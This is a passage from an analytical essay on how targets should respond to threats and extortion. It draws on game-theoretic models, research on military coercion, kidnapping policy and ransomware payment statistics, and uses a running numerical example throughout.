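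Wei Dai raised the general problem in reply to Samin. Samin had advised treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, responding to what it does and ignoring what goes on inside it. He had also advised never conceding when one knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. Together these seemed to imply that one should never give in to a stone, yet a driver obviously should swerve to avoid a boulder, or an animal too stupid to predict what drivers do. If drivers should swerve for these, Wei Dai argued, agents have an incentive to make themselves look like part of nature, or to avoid modelling others in any detail.

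They can also send something else in their place. Another reader gave the example of customer service staff who keep their jobs by giving complainers nothing and never escalating a call. The customer can't change the company's decision by arguing with staff who have no authority over it.

Samin replied that the answer depends on why the boulder is there. By a stone he had meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. A driver should swerve if swerving doesn't affect how many boulders come. But if someone made the boulder, or became one, because they expected some drivers to swerve, it is a threat, even if they never thought about this particular driver. Another reader argued that an agent that acts like a rock for one encounter and enjoys the proceeds afterwards is still an agent, and that if someone sent the rock, the agent to consider is the sender. The same reply applies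 to the sadist who acquired the taste in order to be paid, and to the threatener who signed a contract before sending the letter.

Courts face a similar choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that readily excusing people who gave in to threats may encourage more threats, whereas excusing people who acted because of a storm does not make storms more likely.

Samin's answer seems right in principle, but it requires the target to know the boulder's history, and a driver has only a few seconds and sees only a rock. The driver doesn't need to be right every time, though. In the running example, disguising a threat as an accident benefits the threatener only if the disguise works more than one time in five, the same limit as under the probabilistic rule.

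Suppose real accidents offer the target the same choice between losing 4 and losing 10. Consider two ways of inspecting boulders:

- A strict inspection mistakes a disguised threat for an accident 10 per cent of the time, and recognises 70 per cent of real accidents. Disguised threats lose their makers half a unit on average, so they stay away. The target loses 5.8 units on average in a real accident.
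- A lenient inspection mistakes 25 per cent of disguised threats for accidents, and recognises 95 per cent of real ones. The target loses only 4.3 units in a real accident, but a disguised threat now gains its maker a quarter of a unit.

Schelling describes the same trade-off in military warning systems, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but at a given level of spending, reducing one usually increases the other. If a failed disguise has no penalty for its maker, any inspection that sometimes makes mistakes will fail to deter disguises.

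### Claims that the other side sees unclearly

The target may know the other party's preferences perfectly and still be unsure what that party has done. For example, one state may build on a disputed island while another can't tell whether the buildings are civilian or military. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) shows that this uncertainty is enough to cause conflict.

In Wolitzky's model, a claimant demands a share x of a surplus worth 1, and x can exceed 1. A responder sees only a noisy signal of x, then accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, the claimant gets x and the responder gets 1 − x, which is negative if x is above 1. If the responder rejects, both get 0.

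If the responder always accepted, the claimant would demand more than the whole surplus, and accepting would be a mistake. Always rejecting can be an equilibrium, because the claimant then loses nothing by demanding too much, and the responder is right to reject such a demand. When the signal is informative enough, there are also equilibria in which the parties sometimes agree. In all of these the claimant demands exactly 1, the whole surplus. The responder gets 0 whether it accepts or rejects, so it is willing to reject, and in the equilibrium with the fewest conflicts it rejects whenever the signal is above a cutoff.

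The cutoff has to make it unprofitable for the claimant to take a little more. Taking more is worth more if the responder accepts, but also makes a high signal and a rejection more likely. At the right cutoff, these two effects cancel out. With normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is half the surplus, Wolitzky's equation gives a cutoff of about 1.26 and agreement 70 per cent of the time. When the standard deviation equals the whole surplus, the cutoff is about 0.70 and the parties agree only 38 per cent of the time. (Wolitzky gives the 70 per cent for a variance of one half, but the equation gives about 56 per cent there.)

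In this equilibrium, the responder knows that the claimant has taken exactly 1, so it knows that a high signal is only noise. It rejects the high signal anyway, because the claimant would take advantage of any allowance for noise. A driver who swerves for every boulder that might be natural can be exploited in the same way.

Talking doesn't help, because a claimant will send whichever message makes the responder most willing to accept, whatever it has taken. Repetition can help if both parties see the signal. The claimant can then take less than everything, and both understand that a signal above an agreed level must lead to conflict. If the responder accepts despite such a signal, restraint may break down permanently. When only the responder sees the signal, Wolitzky finds that a large class of strategies can't deter the claimant from taking everything, although patient players can make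 conflict rare. If a single rejection leads to permanent conflict, the parties are almost certain to reach that conflict eventually.

When both parties make claims in turn, each does better if the other sees its claims clearly and it sees the other's claims poorly. Wolitzky suggests that a firm may benefit from skilled lawyers who write its offers and a chief executive who is too busy to read the replies. Parties that want to avoid learning about each other's commitments have a similar motive, but in Wolitzky's case conflict can result without anyone committing too early.

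### Caution without known probabilities

A target may have too little experience of a certain kind of demand to trust any estimate of whether the threat will be carried out. Governments have the same difficulty when they prepare for attacks. In *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) propose that governments first decide on the worst average result they can accept, then choose the option that would still meet that standard under the largest error in their estimates.

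This can lead to choices that don't maximise the expected payoff. In their example, a government divides its budget between high-technology forces and large traditional ones. High-technology forces reduce the average damage from an attack but are more likely to fail catastrophically, while traditional forces protect better against the worst losses. Wanting a margin for error changes how much the government spends and how it divides the money.

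The rule can also reverse the target's choice in the running example. Suppose the target estimates a 30 per cent chance that the threatener will execute the threat. Refusing then loses 3 units on average and conceding loses 4, so a target that trusts the estimate refuses. Now suppose the target doesn't trust the estimate and can accept an average loss of up to 5 units. Refusing stays within that limit only if the true probability is at most 50 per cent. Conceding stays within it whatever the probability is, so the target concedes.

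If the target could accept a loss of only 3.5 units, it would refuse, because conceding would certainly lose more than that, while refusing would be acceptable if the true probability were at most 35 per cent. So two targets with the same payoffs and the same estimate can act in opposite ways if they can accept different losses.

Caution can also favor either conceding or refusing. A target that doesn't know how likely the threat is to be carried out and prepares for the worst will concede, since it would rather lose 4 units for certain than risk losing 10. Samin's advice never to concede to a threatener with unknown payoffs is also cautious, but it guards against attracting more threats rather than against the harm threatened now.

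## How the opponent's abilities change the best response

A target that knows something about its opponent's abilities can do better than prepare for the worst. Its best response depends on how well the opponent can predict the target, commit itself, inflict harm and withstand retaliation. Greater ability doesn't always help the opponent. A threatener that predicts well gives targets a reason to refuse, and states that outspend their targets on arms have had more of their demands refused.

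### How accurate the prediction must be

Suppose the threatener reads the target's policy correctly with probability a, threatens only targets it expects to concede, and always executes the threat after a refusal. Let H be the harm an executed threat does to the target, and D the amount demanded. A target that always concedes gets a threat only when the threatener reads it correctly, so it loses aD on average. A target that always refuses gets a threat only when the threatener misreads it, so it loses (1 − a)H on average. Refusing is better when (1 − a)H is less than aD, that is, when a is greater than H/(H + D).

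In the running example H is 10 and D is 4, so refusing is better on average only if the threatener is right more than 71 per cent of the time. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, a refuser loses 2 units on average and a conceder loses 3.2. With a harm of $1,000,000 and a demand of $1,000, as in the blackmail letter, the threatener must be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

The comparison is ex ante, so it gives a causal theorist who already has the letter no reason to refuse.

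The formula also assumes that the threatener misreads refusers and conceders equally often. More generally, refusing is better when the ratio of a refuser's chance of being threatened to a conceder's is below D/H, which is 0.4 here. If a threatener threatens 20 per cent of conceders and 5 per cent of refusers, the ratio is 0.25, so refusing is better even though the threatener misses most conceders.

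The same test applies when a share r of opponents are responsive, the rest threaten everyone, and the target can't tell them apart. If responsive opponents never misread a policy, a refuser gets a threat with probability 1 − r and a conceder always gets one. Refusing is then better when r is above 1 − D/H, which is again 60 per cent in the running example. If responsive opponents sometimes misread policies, r must be higher, above (H − D)/(a(H + D) − D).

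| Accuracy of responsive opponents | Share of opponents that must be responsive |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 71% or less | No share is enough |

All these figures assume that a refusal always brings the full harm. If threateners carry out their threats only half the time, the expected harm is 5 units. An accuracy of 56 per cent is then enough to justify refusing, as is a 20 per cent share of responsive opponents if they never err.

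### When a threatener ignores its own prediction

A threatener whose predictions are fairly accurate may still have no reason to act on them. In the running example, it gains from a threat if the chance of a concession is above one in five. Suppose its predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. If more than 43 per cent of all targets concede, even a target it predicts will refuse has a better than one in five chance of conceding, so the threatener does best to threaten everyone. If fewer than one target in 13 concedes, even a target it predicts will concede has a less than one in five chance of doing so, and the threatener does best to threaten nobody.

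The best policy for one target therefore depends on what the others do. If a third of targets concede, the threatener threatens only those it predicts will concede, and refusers lose 2.5 units on average while conceders lose 3. If half concede, it threatens everyone, and refusers lose 10 while conceders lose 4. More accurate predictions narrow the range of concession rates at which the threatener threatens everyone. If its predictions are right 95 per cent of the time, it threatens predicted refusers only when more than 83 per cent of all targets concede.

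### Spending money and tying hands

States that want to bind themselves to a threat usually move troops rather than sign contracts. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argues that most models don't capture how this works. Spending money that it can't recover shows how much a state values the prize, but gives it no reason to fight later. In the running example, a threatener that had spent 2 units in advance would still lose 1 more by executing. A forfeit gives the threatener a reason to execute, but the threatener loses nothing if the target concedes. Mobilising an army combines the two, because the state pays for the army whatever happens, and the army raises its chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down.

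In Slantchev's model, a defender holds some territory that a challenger wants. Each chooses how much to mobilise, and the chance of winning a war depends on the ratio of their forces. In a simplified case, each side knows what the territory is worth to the other, and neither gains by striking first. Suppose the territory is worth 0.8 to each side and the defender has mobilised 0.1. A war would inflict further losses of 0.3 on the challenger and 0.2 on the defender.

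- Once the challenger mobilises more than 0.06, its chance of winning is above 37.5 per cent and it would rather attack than back down. Its threat is credible, but the defender would still rather fight than give way.
- The defender gives way once its own chance of winning falls below 25 per cent. To achieve that, the challenger must mobilise just over 0.3, which leaves it a gain of about 0.5.
- If the challenger only wanted to fight, it would do best to mobilise about 0.18, and would gain about 0.03 on average.

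So winning without a war takes a larger army than fighting one. If a war would cost the defender only 0.08, the challenger would have to mobilise 0.9 to make it give way, which is more than the territory is worth. The challenger would do better to mobilise 0.18 and attack. Slantchev also shows that bluffing is possible when the defender doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory. For example, a challenger that valued it at 0.35 wouldn't attack with an army of 0.3, but would gain 0.05 if the defender gave way.

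A target that concedes with a calculated probability can concede more often to an opponent that must give up some of its payoff to commit. If the threatener in the running example had to give up 1 unit to make its threat credible, it would gain 3 from a concession and lose 2 by executing the threat. The target could then concede almost 40 per cent of the time, instead of 20, and still make the threat unprofitable.

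In *Military Threats*, Slantchev develops the theory and concludes that such threats can work very well but can't be cheap. Strong states may have to mobilise far more than the issue seems to warrant.

The history of such demands provides some evidence for this. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it didn't. Targets complied in full with half the demands that came with a show of force, such as a mobilisation or conspicuous manoeuvres, but with only 12.5 per cent of the others. These are raw comparisons, and states may move troops mainly when they care most about the outcome. Tying hands in public seems to have helped less. Targets complied with 40 per cent of democracies' demands and 42.1 per cent of other states', although many theorists expect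 democracies to make more credible threats because voters punish leaders who back down. *Strength in Signals* (Post 2014), a master's thesis, compared shows of force and found that those that tied the threatener's hands increased compliance, but spending more did not.

### Why targets refuse strong states

If the demand stays the same, an opponent that can inflict more harm gives the target more reason to concede. Doubling the harm in the running example to 20 units raises the required accuracy from 71 to 83 per cent, and the required share of responsive opponents from 60 to 80 per cent. This gives some reason to expect strong states to get their way more often.

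In Sechser's data, by contrast, targets complied less often with stronger threateners. Targets complied in full in 41.4 per cent of all cases, but in only 36.2 per cent of those where the threatener spent more on its military than the target, compared with 59.6 per cent of the rest. Threateners with nuclear weapons succeeded against targets without them in 6 of 33 cases (18.2 per cent), compared with 45.8 per cent of all other cases. Only one of the six successes, a Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956, plausibly involved the possible use of nuclear weapons.

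Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* attributes this to the size of the demands. In the model, the target owns something worth 1 and the threatener demands a share of it. If the target refuses, they fight a war for all of it. A war would cost tough targets less than weak ones, and the threatener can't tell which kind it faces. It can make a demand that every target will accept, or a larger one that only weak targets will accept. Let w, s and c be the costs of a war to a weak target, a tough target and the threatener, respectively. The larger demand is better for the threatener if the proportion of tough targets is below (w − s)/(w + c).

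Greater strength lowers c and raises both w and s. The next table compares two threateners, with numbers chosen to fit the model.

| | Weaker threatener | Stronger threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 50% | 70% |
| Cost of war to the threatener | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cost of war to a tough target | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Cost of war to a weak target | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Safe demand | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Risky demand | 0.7 | 1 |
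| Risky demand is better if the share of tough targets is below | 25% | 37.5% |

A high rate of refusal can be a sign that a threatener is strong. If one target in three is tough, the weaker threatener asks for 0.6 and always gets it. The stronger one demands everything, and although a third of its targets refuse, it still averages a higher payoff, 0.87.

Larger demands also change what the target should do. The thresholds for accuracy and for the share of responsive opponents depend only on the ratio of demand to harm, so the target's best policy stays the same if an opponent can inflict twice the harm and demands twice as much.

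Another unexpected result of the model is that threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness. Threateners still make demands of such targets, but smaller ones, which the targets have less reason to refuse. If the parties may clash again, even a weak target may refuse a demand it would otherwise accept, because passing as tough will bring a smaller demand next time. For example, if both sides now value a later dispute half as much as the present one, a weak target facing the stronger threatener would accept a demand of at most 0.925, although it would accept 1 in a single encounter.

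*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) adds that a threatener could compensate the target for this loss of reputation by demanding less or paying something in return. Strong states are more likely to underestimate the loss and offer too little. Sechser's example is the Soviet Union's demand for Finnish territory in 1939. Finland refused, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland ultimately ceded more than the Soviets had demanded before the war.

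Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro offer a different explanation in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. For a threat to work, the target must believe that refusing will bring the harm and that conceding will avert it. Let p be the chance of harm after a refusal and q the chance of the same harm after a concession. In the running example, refusing loses 10p and conceding loses 4 + 10q, so the target should concede only if p − q is above 0.4. Increasing the coercer's power raises both p and q, because little stops a strong state from attacking a target that has complied. If p rises from 0.7 to 1 and q from 0.1 to 0.65, then p − q falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and a target that would have conceded now refuses.

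Cebul and colleagues tested part of this by asking a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. Respondents were more willing to comply when China's threats and assurances were both credible. Making China more powerful made its threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a history of restraint made its assurances more credible. The experiment separates the two kinds of credibility, which the historical success rates can't do, though survey respondents may not reason like a government in a crisis.

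If a target can earn a reputation, as Sechser supposes, refusing today reduces later demands. Cebul and colleagues think that targets often refuse because they expect further demands whether or not they concede. A target in that position may as well keep what it can, even though refusing won't deter later demands.

Some scholars think strength helps more than this. Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority gives states an advantage in crises. Slantchev thinks that strong states can get better terms and also run less risk of war, provided they mobilise enough. They may mobilise too little if they underestimate how much the issue matters to the target, which would fit the refusals in Sechser's data. The data also leave out demands that states never had to make openly. If strong states get much of what they want without open demands, the recorded cases are the ones where targets were already inclined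 to resist.

### An opponent that can withstand retaliation

A target that can retaliate raises the threatener's loss from executing a threat. Suppose retaliation adds 9 units to that loss in the running example, for a total of 10. Threats are then unprofitable as long as the target concedes less than 71 per cent of the time. A target that concedes 70 per cent of the time loses 5.8 units on average if a threat comes anyway, compared with 8.8 for a target that can't retaliate and has to refuse four times in five to keep threats unprofitable.

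An opponent that can withstand retaliation removes this advantage. If its total loss from carrying out the threat is only 0.2 units, the target can concede less than 5 per cent of the time. The promise to retaliate is itself a threat, so it needs a commitment or a reputation to be credible.

Strong opponents can often do great harm and lose little by carrying out a threat. The greater harm gives the target more reason to concede to a present threat, but the smaller loss means the target must refuse more often to deter future ones. Suppose the harm is 100 units, the demand is still 4, and the threatener loses 0.1 by carrying out the threat. Conceding then loses the target 4 units instead of 100, but the target must concede less than 2.5 per cent of the time to keep threats unprofitable. Refusing every time is better than conceding every time only if more than 96 per cent of opponents are responsive.

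### Iran, and opponents made up of many people

These calculations treat the opponent as one person with settled aims. Slantchev admits that this assumption is problematic for states, but defends it partly by arguing that a small group usually makes the decisions in a crisis. Jervis, however, argues in *Rational Deterrence* that many findings about deterrence don't fit rational actors, since governments often behave inconsistently and choose policies that serve their aims badly.

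*Iran and FDT*, an April 2026 essay written during a war between the United States and Iran, applies this worry to functional decision theory. It describes Iran as the closest real example of a state that never gives in, and argues that the policy has served Iran badly. Sanctions and bombing have devastated its economy, and many of its richest and best-educated citizens have left.

The essay's main explanation is that refusal deters only an opponent that calculates as a single actor. American administrations change every four or eight years, and a new one may convince itself that Iran will concede. But turnover alone doesn't necessarily make refusing a mistake. Suppose each administration demands 4 units once a year for four years, inflicts 10 units of harm if refused, and stops after one refusal. A refuser then loses 10 units per administration and a conceder loses 16. Refusing is worse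 only if each refusal avoids fewer than 2.5 concessions. If the opponent instead repeats the harm every year, as with sanctions that continue for decades, the refuser loses 40 units per administration and would have done better to concede.

The essay also argues that Iran never chose this policy as a commitment. The policy grew out of revolutionary ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup, and appearing to submit would endanger the government at home. This origin matters less for deterrence than the essay suggests, because a threatener that expects a refusal has the same reason not to make the threat, whatever causes the refusal. It matters more once deterrence has failed, because a government constrained by domestic politics can't make an exception when conceding would be better. The essay adds that outsiders who see the stance as an irrational political choice may try to change it by interfering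 in Iran's politics.

The essay also points out that Iran's adversaries have real interests in its nuclear programme and its allied forces in the region. Some of what they do is therefore not extortion, and they would do it even to a state they knew would refuse to concede. In such a conflict both sides may gain from a compromise that a policy of never conceding rules out.

A reader objected that functional decision theory recommends refusing to give in only when the opponent can simulate the target well and acts on the result, which the reader thought almost never happens. This is a fair defence of the theory, and it makes Iran a poor test of it. A functional decision theorist in charge of Iran would first have asked how well Washington could predict a refusal, and whether the prediction would change what Washington did. But "almost never" is too strong if it assumes that the opponent must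 predict almost perfectly. That accuracy is necessary when the harm is a thousand times the demand, but in the running example it is enough for the opponent to be right three times in four and act on its predictions.

It is also hard to know what a more accommodating Iran would have gained. Nobody can count the threats that its reputation prevented, and its adversaries might have punished it anyway. Cebul and colleagues mention Libya, which dismantled its nuclear programme after repeatedly seeking assurances in 2003 that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against the same government.

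### When both sides become more capable

Better prediction could make policies converge by removing the reason for threats. However severe the threatened harm, a target should refuse an opponent that acts on its predictions if those predictions are accurate enough, and the accuracy required is always below 100 per cent. The opponent also benefits from accuracy, at least at first. If half of all targets concede, an opponent that can't predict gains 1.5 units per target by threatening everyone, while one that predicts perfectly gains 2 by threatening only those that will concede. Once targets learn that it spares refusers, they have a reason to refuse. If they all do, the opponent makes no threats and no target is harmed.

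The threatener would then have been better off without its ability to predict, because it gained 1.5 units per target before and now gains nothing. It therefore has a reason to ignore its predictions and to let targets know that it does. This is the symmetry objection again, and improvements in the targets' own judgement can make it worse.

Suppose targets concede only to threateners they believe would threaten anyone, and judge this correctly with probability b. A threatener that does threaten everyone gains 4 when the target judges it correctly and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 5b − 1 per target. A threatener that acts on its predictions, and can foresee which targets will misjudge it, threatens only those and gains an average of 4(1 − b) per target.

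| How often targets judge correctly | Gain from threatening everyone | Gain from acting on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 3 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 |

Once targets predict correctly more than 56 per cent of the time, a threatener does better by ignoring predictions, and its advantage grows as the targets become more accurate. Targets that refused every threatener would remove this advantage, but any opponent that had already committed itself would still harm them. Faster ways to commit also leave targets less time to find out whether an opponent has done so.

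Greater destructive power also makes agreement less likely, unless the opponent's predictions improve too. If the harm in the running example rose from 10 units to 1,000 and the demand stayed at 4, refusing would be the better policy only if the threatener's error rate were below 0.4 per cent, down from 29 per cent.

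## Norms of refusal among many targets

A threatener that can't tell targets apart must decide based on how the whole population responds. The probabilistic rule's limit of one concession in five then applies to the population instead of a single target. If a share s of targets refuse, a committed threatener in the running example averages 4 − 5s units per threat, so it makes an average loss once more than 80 per cent of targets refuse.

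Refusal is then a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. If every target refuses, the threatener makes no threats and nobody loses anything. If every target concedes, each loses 4 units. A target that refuses while most others concede loses 10, and in a population of 1,000 its refusal lowers the threatener's average gain by only 0.005 units. Unless almost exactly 800 of the others refuse, its choice doesn't affect whether the threatener makes threats.

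According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the same problem affects any general measure against extortion. Agents have reason to support such measures as long as they don't know whether they will make or face future threats. But each can leave the work to others, and the most vulnerable have the most reason to contribute.

### Below and above 80 per cent

The next table shows what targets lose as refusal becomes more common.

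| Share that refuse | Threatener's average gain per threat | A refuser loses | A conceder loses | Average loss per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 79% | 0.05 | 10 | 4 | 8.74 |
| 81% | Below 0, so no threats come | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A target that faces a threat does better by conceding when the population is below the threshold, but above it no one makes threats, so a target loses nothing by having a policy of refusing. A population can therefore settle in either state, and two targets with the same payoffs and the same way of reasoning can sensibly follow opposite policies if they live in different populations.

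Targets are worst off when the share who refuse is just below the threshold. Persuading 79 per cent of them to refuse more than doubles their average loss, but raising the share to 81 per cent eliminates it. Someone who judged the campaign by its results partway through would therefore end it.

A functional decision theorist may refuse even when the share of targets who always refuse is below the threshold that stops threats, if enough others reason the same way. Suppose 75 per cent of targets always refuse and another 10 per cent all reason the same way. If that 10 per cent concede, threats continue and each of them loses 4. If they refuse, the share of refusers rises to 85 per cent and the threats stop. A functional decision theorist in this group treats its choice as the group's choice and refuses, while a causal decision theorist concedes once threatened. But if only 60 per cent always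 refuse, the group is too small to reach the threshold, and refusing would raise each member's loss from 4 to 10.

### Precedent, law and punishment

Threateners rarely know what share of targets would refuse, so they judge from past cases. If the last ten targets included eight who refused and two who conceded, the threats would have broken even on average. If one of those refusals had been a concession, the average gain would have been half a unit per threat, and threatening would look worthwhile. A well-publicised case can therefore influence threateners far more than one target's share of the population would suggest. A concession also counts for more than a refusal as a precedent, because it takes four refusals to cancel out one concession.

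Jenkins (2018) describes such a sequence in Brazil in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the American research organisation RAND. In September 1969, the government released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador, whom guerrillas had kidnapped. It gave in again over the Japanese consul general in February 1970, released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador in June, and eventually released 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. The guerrillas won every negotiation, but the government eventually defeated them by following each release with mass arrests. It made about 8,000 arrests around the time of the last kidnapping.

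The American policy of refusal also began with a single case. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about the demand, he said the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the group murdered two Americans and a Belgian. According to Jenkins, Nixon's answer became general policy.

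A law can change many targets' behaviour at once. In the running example, the penalty for conceding must exceed 6 units, the same threshold as for the forfeit in a target's own contract. If the authorities detect only half of all payments, the penalty must exceed 12. England's old law against paying off pirates worked this way. Italy and Colombia also banned ransom payments for a time, but Jenkins finds little apparent effect. He warns that a ban may drive negotiations underground and that many people would find it repugnant to prosecute a hostage's family. Secret payments are the worst case for a norm, because kidnappers still collect the money while other targets believe that nearly everyone refuses.

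A government can also bar insurers from reimbursing ransoms. Britain did this for ransoms paid to terrorists, according to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, a 2015 article in favour of paying. In the running example, a fully insured target loses nothing by conceding. Without insurance it loses 4, which is still less than the 10 it would lose by refusing, so this measure alone wouldn't make it refuse.

Third parties can punish the threatener instead. If making a threat brings an expected punishment of 2 units, threats stop being worthwhile once 40 per cent of targets refuse. If the expected punishment is more than 4 units, they aren't worthwhile even if everyone concedes. This fits Jenkins's report that kidnapping is uncommon inside the United States, where families routinely pay ransoms but kidnappers are likely to go to prison. He concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs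 reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. However, punishment is itself a public good, because whoever hunts the kidnappers bears the expense and danger for everyone else.

### Threats made by mistake

Even when nearly everyone refuses, some threats still come from newcomers who don't know the norm or threateners who misjudge it. Suppose 90 per cent of 1,000 targets refuse, and each year 20 of the 1,000 receive a threat by mistake. A refuser then expects to lose 0.2 units a year and a conceder 0.08. The difference is small, but a refuser gets nothing in return for it, because conceders benefit equally from the norm.

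Suppose half of the refusers who suffer the harm decide to concede next time. The share of targets that refuse then falls by 1 per cent of its current value each year, and drops below 80 per cent after 12 years. Threateners now gain from making threats, so every target receives one. Each target can save 6 units by conceding, so the norm collapses much faster than it eroded.

Mistakes don't always have this effect. A threatener that meets a refusal loses a unit and may tell others, which makes the norm better known. The norm may also be easy to enforce. In the population above, about two of the 20 mistaken threats each year lead to a concession, so the authorities need to find and punish only two people. If half of the population refused and everyone received threats, they would have to punish 500 people. Enforcing a norm of refusal is therefore much harder at first than when most people already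 follow it.

### Kidnapping

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the best-known estimate in favour of refusal. It compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for paying, such as France, Germany and Italy. It models kidnappings as random events whose underlying rate can change, and estimates when that rate changed and how it responded to kidnappers' successes. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers' successful negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the range was 26 to 57 per cent.

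The groups differed less in behaviour than their reputations suggest. Jenkins reports from the same study that, from 2001 to 2013, kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases with American hostages and 23.8 per cent of cases with hostages from the ten paying countries. At the lower rate, kidnapping is worthwhile only if a concession is worth more than about eight times what the kidnappers lose when they get nothing, compared with a little over three times at the higher rate.

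Jenkins finds little evidence that the American policy deters kidnappers. A database of terrorist incidents lists 356 Americans kidnapped from 1970 to 2016, about eight a year, with no clear drop after 1973. It lists 149 cases for British citizens, 143 for French and 108 for German. The United States and Britain, which have the firmest policies of refusal, head the list, though they may also have had more citizens in dangerous places. Jenkins also reviews two newer studies, one from West Point and one from the think tank New America that covered 1,185 Western hostages. Neither found any sign that kidnappers prefer citizens of countries that pay.

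These results conflict with Brandt and colleagues' claim that refusing protected Americans and Britons in particular. They conflict less with the claim that ransoms encourage kidnapping. Kidnappers often take whoever is available, and criminal gangs sell hostages to terrorist groups. If kidnappers don't know a victim's nationality beforehand, one country's refusal lowers the expected ransom for every foreigner, and its own citizens get no special protection. Comparing nationalities would then show no effect even if refusal deterred kidnapping in general.

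Jenkins cautiously judges that there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it. This would be expected if a single ransom makes up for several failures. But concessions could also be followed by more violence for another reason. In *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, Bueno de Mesquita (2005) proposes that only the moderates in a terrorist organisation accept concessions. Violence would then increase because the remaining members are more militant, not because they expect to be paid.

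Some kidnappers want publicity, or human shields against bombing. If these benefits alone outweigh the expense and risk of holding a hostage, no level of refusal to pay ransom will deter them.

Hostages bear much of the burden of refusal. Jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of those from other Western countries, according to the West Point study. Jenkins attributes part of the difference to the groups' hatred of the United States, and the figures don't distinguish that from the effect of the refusal policy. They are consistent with a target refusing while others pay, since the target suffers the harm and any resulting deterrence also protects the others.

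### Ransomware

Ransomware criminals break into an organisation's computers, encrypt or steal its data, and demand money to restore it or keep it secret. Victims now refuse to pay much more often than they used to. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, found that 19 per cent of its cases ended in payment in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest figure so far, compared with 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The rate was about 85 per cent in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*, which quotes a Coveware report.

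Coveware has an interest in these figures because it belongs to Veeam, which sells data backup, and both benefit if customers prepare to recover without paying. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) acknowledges that its cases are not a representative sample. Official reports are not always an independent check, since ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency team, repeats Coveware's figure of 23 per cent.

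Chainalysis, which sells analysis of cryptocurrency payments, also reports a fall in the payment rate, from 63.8 per cent in 2024 to 28.8 per cent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Over the same period, the number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by half. If Chainalysis calculates the rate by dividing payments by claimed attacks, that rise alone would have lowered it to about 43 per cent if the number of payments had stayed the same. Some of the apparent increase in refusal could then be due to criminals claiming more attacks.

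A payment rate of 19 per cent would make threats unprofitable in the running example but doesn't make ransomware unprofitable, because the threshold depends on what attackers gain and lose. The average payment in Coveware's cases was about $1.88 million, so even with four in five victims refusing, a case brought in about $357,000 on average. Most payments were much smaller, with a median of $150,000. If an attack cost $5,000 and each victim who paid gave $150,000, attacks would become unprofitable only once about 97 per cent of victims refused. Computing reports that total ransomware revenue hardly changed in 2025, as larger payments offset the drop in their number.

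Attackers have also adapted to refusal. Some attack many victims cheaply and ask for less, and Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that this produces an above-average payment rate. Others choose victims who are especially likely to pay, and if they can recognise such victims, they don't need to care how often everyone else refuses. One group stole confidential files from prominent law firms, and its success helped raise the average payment by 176 per cent in a single quarter while the median halved.

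Payment rates can fall without victims following a norm. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) explains the fall mainly by victims' doubts about what they would get for their money. When police took over the LockBit group's systems in 2024, they found data that victims had paid the group to delete. Only 15 per cent of Coveware's clients paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it, in which case victims can't verify that they have received anything. In the running example, if conceding fails to prevent the harm more than 60 per cent of the time, a target loses less by refusing even if everyone else pays, and its refusal benefits other potential victims as a side effect.

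The British government wants to require some ransomware victims to refuse to pay. Jackson's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* (2025) reports that government departments are already banned from paying. In July 2025, the government announced that it would extend the ban to all public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, including hospitals, schools and local councils. Other businesses would have to tell the government before paying. Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026), a law firm's commentary from February, still describes these measures as proposals.

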